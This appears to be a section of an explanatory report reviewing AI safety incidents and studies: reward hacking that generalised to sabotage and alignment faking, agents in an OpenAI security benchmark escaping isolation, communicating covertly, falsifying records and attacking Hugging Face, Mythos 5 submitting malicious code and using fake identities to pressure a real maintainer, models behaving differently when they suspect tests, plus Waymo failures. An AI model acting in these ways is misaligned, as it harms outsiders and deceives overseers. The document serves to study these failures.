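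*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, tested whether cheating on graded tasks leads to other misconduct. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model extra text describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where they knew these cheats would work. They did not train it to do anything else wrong.

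The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. When it was asked to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as normal. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was faking good intentions in half of its answers. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, so a tester who only chatted with it would have passed it.

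The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that it had been generalising from cheating to being the sort of agent that does bad things, and that permission stopped it from doing so. The percentages don't measure how often ordinary training makes a model generalise this way, because the researchers had described the cheats to the model and chosen tasks where the cheats worked.

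### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. It had also switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

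Neither kind of isolation held. The agents all got their software packages from one shared service, and some found that they could use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

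The trouble mostly started with tasks that seem to have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

The agents had also misunderstood how they would be scored, which was largely why they attacked a real company. Within hours they had found a way to produce the proof without breaking into anything, but they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have handed in the data and passed. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and found that 97 were seeking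 information about the scorer or access to it.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. OpenAI does train its models to work together through an official tool, and when it reviewed its training records, it found agents improvising other channels even when they didn't have the tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

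The main model had also trained while an earlier message board and unintended internet access were both available. OpenAI wiped the shared service on 6 July, after agents had taken control of it and caused an outage. Testing resumed the next day, and within a day agents were leaving each other messages again. The wipe had removed the old messages but not what the model had learned in training.

These explanations come mainly from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR had agreed that scope with OpenAI, which chose the dates covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications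 METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to break into outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and software of a released product. The result is preliminary and concerns a failure the company already knew about. In Go, defences against a known attack also did well until somebody trained a new attacker.

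### A test that included real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem that month. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools while attacking a simulated network, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

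In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also left public notes that agents in later runs found and used, so these runs were not independent either.

The false assumption was that agents would use the internet only as a source of tools and leave the people on it alone. Nothing had escaped from a sandbox. AISI had not told the agents to leave people alone, because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted limits. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, which also occurred in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

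Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which isolation did fail. Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four because it left out some tests that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

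A model in that position has received false information from its own operators, which partly excuses it. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both these cases and the UK one partly on security failures and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

### Replaying the decision

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They went back to the moment before the model submitted its code and made a compaction summary of its work so far, the kind of summary in which the email owner's instruction was lost in the OpenClaw case. They then added up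 to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued from there with simulated tools, so nobody was at risk.

When Mythos 5 was asked separately, with about four additions, most of its answers described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

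The model could answer correctly when asked directly but did not act on that answer, so ignorance does not explain the attack. Similarly, the model in Anthropic's 2025 study behaved well in chat but not in agent tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions, though they lacked the details of Mythos 5's training that could settle this.

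They also listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for their view of the maintainer, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Careless reasoning alone would sometimes have led to the opposite conclusion. The researchers think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

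The same team tested how common the behaviour was by running eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in the models' reasoning when they didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
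|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros support different assurances. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so its zero is evidence of inability, and a more capable successor might attack. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because the attack was out of bounds, which would be a much better reason to trust it if it also held back for that reason when it didn't suspect a test.

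### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of these runs. The later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and never attacks in those. If it attacks in 1% of all scenarios, it attacks in 10% of the ones it doesn't recognise. If it recognised every scenario, its measured attack rate would be zero, however often it would attack in real use. Running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those too.

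A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is following a strategy for a different game from the one it will play after release. Its test results would still carry over if it suspected a test just as often at work, but real jobs probably contain fewer clues that suggest one.

A model's suspicion that a test is fake can also make the results look too alarming. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs. If it acted on the assumption that nobody could get hurt, it may have attacked more freely than it would in a real network, so its 32% could be too high. The attacks still broke its instructions. Such suspicion can also be dangerous in real use. In July, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated and went ahead with an attack.

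Awareness of being tested seems more common in newer models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's audits, which examined the models' internal workings as well as their words. This awareness seemed to shape a real choice in 32% of audit records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether it made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other safety results for the effect of test awareness.

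AISI's evidence is also limited to security challenges run with the developers' cyber filters switched off. Much of it rests on what models wrote in their reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their choices. The researchers had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it flagged a possible simulation so often.

### Stopped school buses and dark traffic lights

Driverless cars offer a check on this because they have driven many millions of miles among strangers and companies must report their crashes. Both cases below involve Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo says its driver has covered more than 20 billion miles in simulation. That figure includes testing as well as training, so it doesn't show how much of the driver's behaviour came from simulated practice. Waymo's driver also learned from data collected on real roads, unlike the GigaFlow driver,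 which learned entirely among simulated road users.

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stop sign. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the lights and sign weren't visible from the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October.

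The angle can't explain all the illegal passes that followed. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five of them came in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. No injuries were reported from these passes. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

The rule was long-standing and well known, but it applies only when another road user, the bus driver, activates it. It then overrides the usual right-of-way rules. The altered Monopoly rules similarly took effect only after a player took a particular action. A tester can drive a very long way without encountering this situation, then encounter it several times a week once the school year starts in a new city.

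The second case came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a human operator to confirm what their sensors detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

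A procedure that works in a small outage can fail in a large one. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 2,400 an hour. If 2,000 requests arrive each hour, hardly any car waits long. If 3,600 arrive, 1,200 cars are in the queue after an hour, and the last of them will wait another half an hour. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A company has good reason to reopen its safety case when its fleet outgrows such procedures.

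Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo nevertheless found that the company's driverless cars crashed less than human drivers in the same cities. Over their first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is stronger evidence than any simulator could provide, because the other road users were real. But the distance is too short to compare deaths alone. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 0.7 deaths over that distance.

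Those crash rates are compatible with the two failures. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child adds crash-free miles to the record, and so does one that blocks a junction without touching anything. The rates also average over mostly ordinary conditions, and the miles they cover were driven before both failures. They are good evidence that the cars crash less than people do on an ordinary day, but weak evidence that the cars obey every rule or will cope when conditions change across a whole city at once.

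A fault in driving software is present in every car that runs it, so many cars can fail at once, just as hundreds of agents from the same model joined one attack. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and get stuck in power cuts, but one driver's bad habit affects only one car.

### Which changes caused the failures

The table sorts the cases by what differed from the setting that the developers or testers had assumed.

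| Case | Rules | Players | Duration | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Unchanged, but the agents misjudged the scoring | Agents meant to work alone met hundreds of others | Long runs raised the risk, and messages outlasted the runs that left them | Faulty isolation, unsolvable tasks, training that rewarded cheating |
| UK test | No stated limit on dealing with outsiders | Real people became targets | Notes from one run reached later ones | Some faulty prompts, willingness to do harm for a task |
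| Anthropic's four cases | Models told they had no internet access | Real systems behind supposedly simulated ones | No clear role | Faulty isolation, motivated reasoning |
| School buses | An old rule that another driver switches on | Buses and children, both expected | More driving meant more encounters | A gap in the driving software |
| Dark traffic lights | A known fallback rule, needed everywhere at once | Many copies of one driver, sharing the same operators | An outage long enough for requests to pile up | Too few operators for the size of the fleet |

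All three language-model cases involve new players, but none of the five cases involves a true change of rules. The sample is small and includes only failures serious enough for someone to publish an account of them. A rule change that made an agent's work only slightly worse would be much less likely to be reported.

The last column matters most for deciding what to repair. Faulty isolation explains how OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face but not why they tried to. If the isolation had held, they would probably still have tried to cheat the scorer, and the damage would have stayed inside the test. Better isolation is therefore worth having, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. But an agent that answers email or maintains public software can't be cut off from the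 people it works with, so after release, preventing harm depends more on the agent's own conduct.
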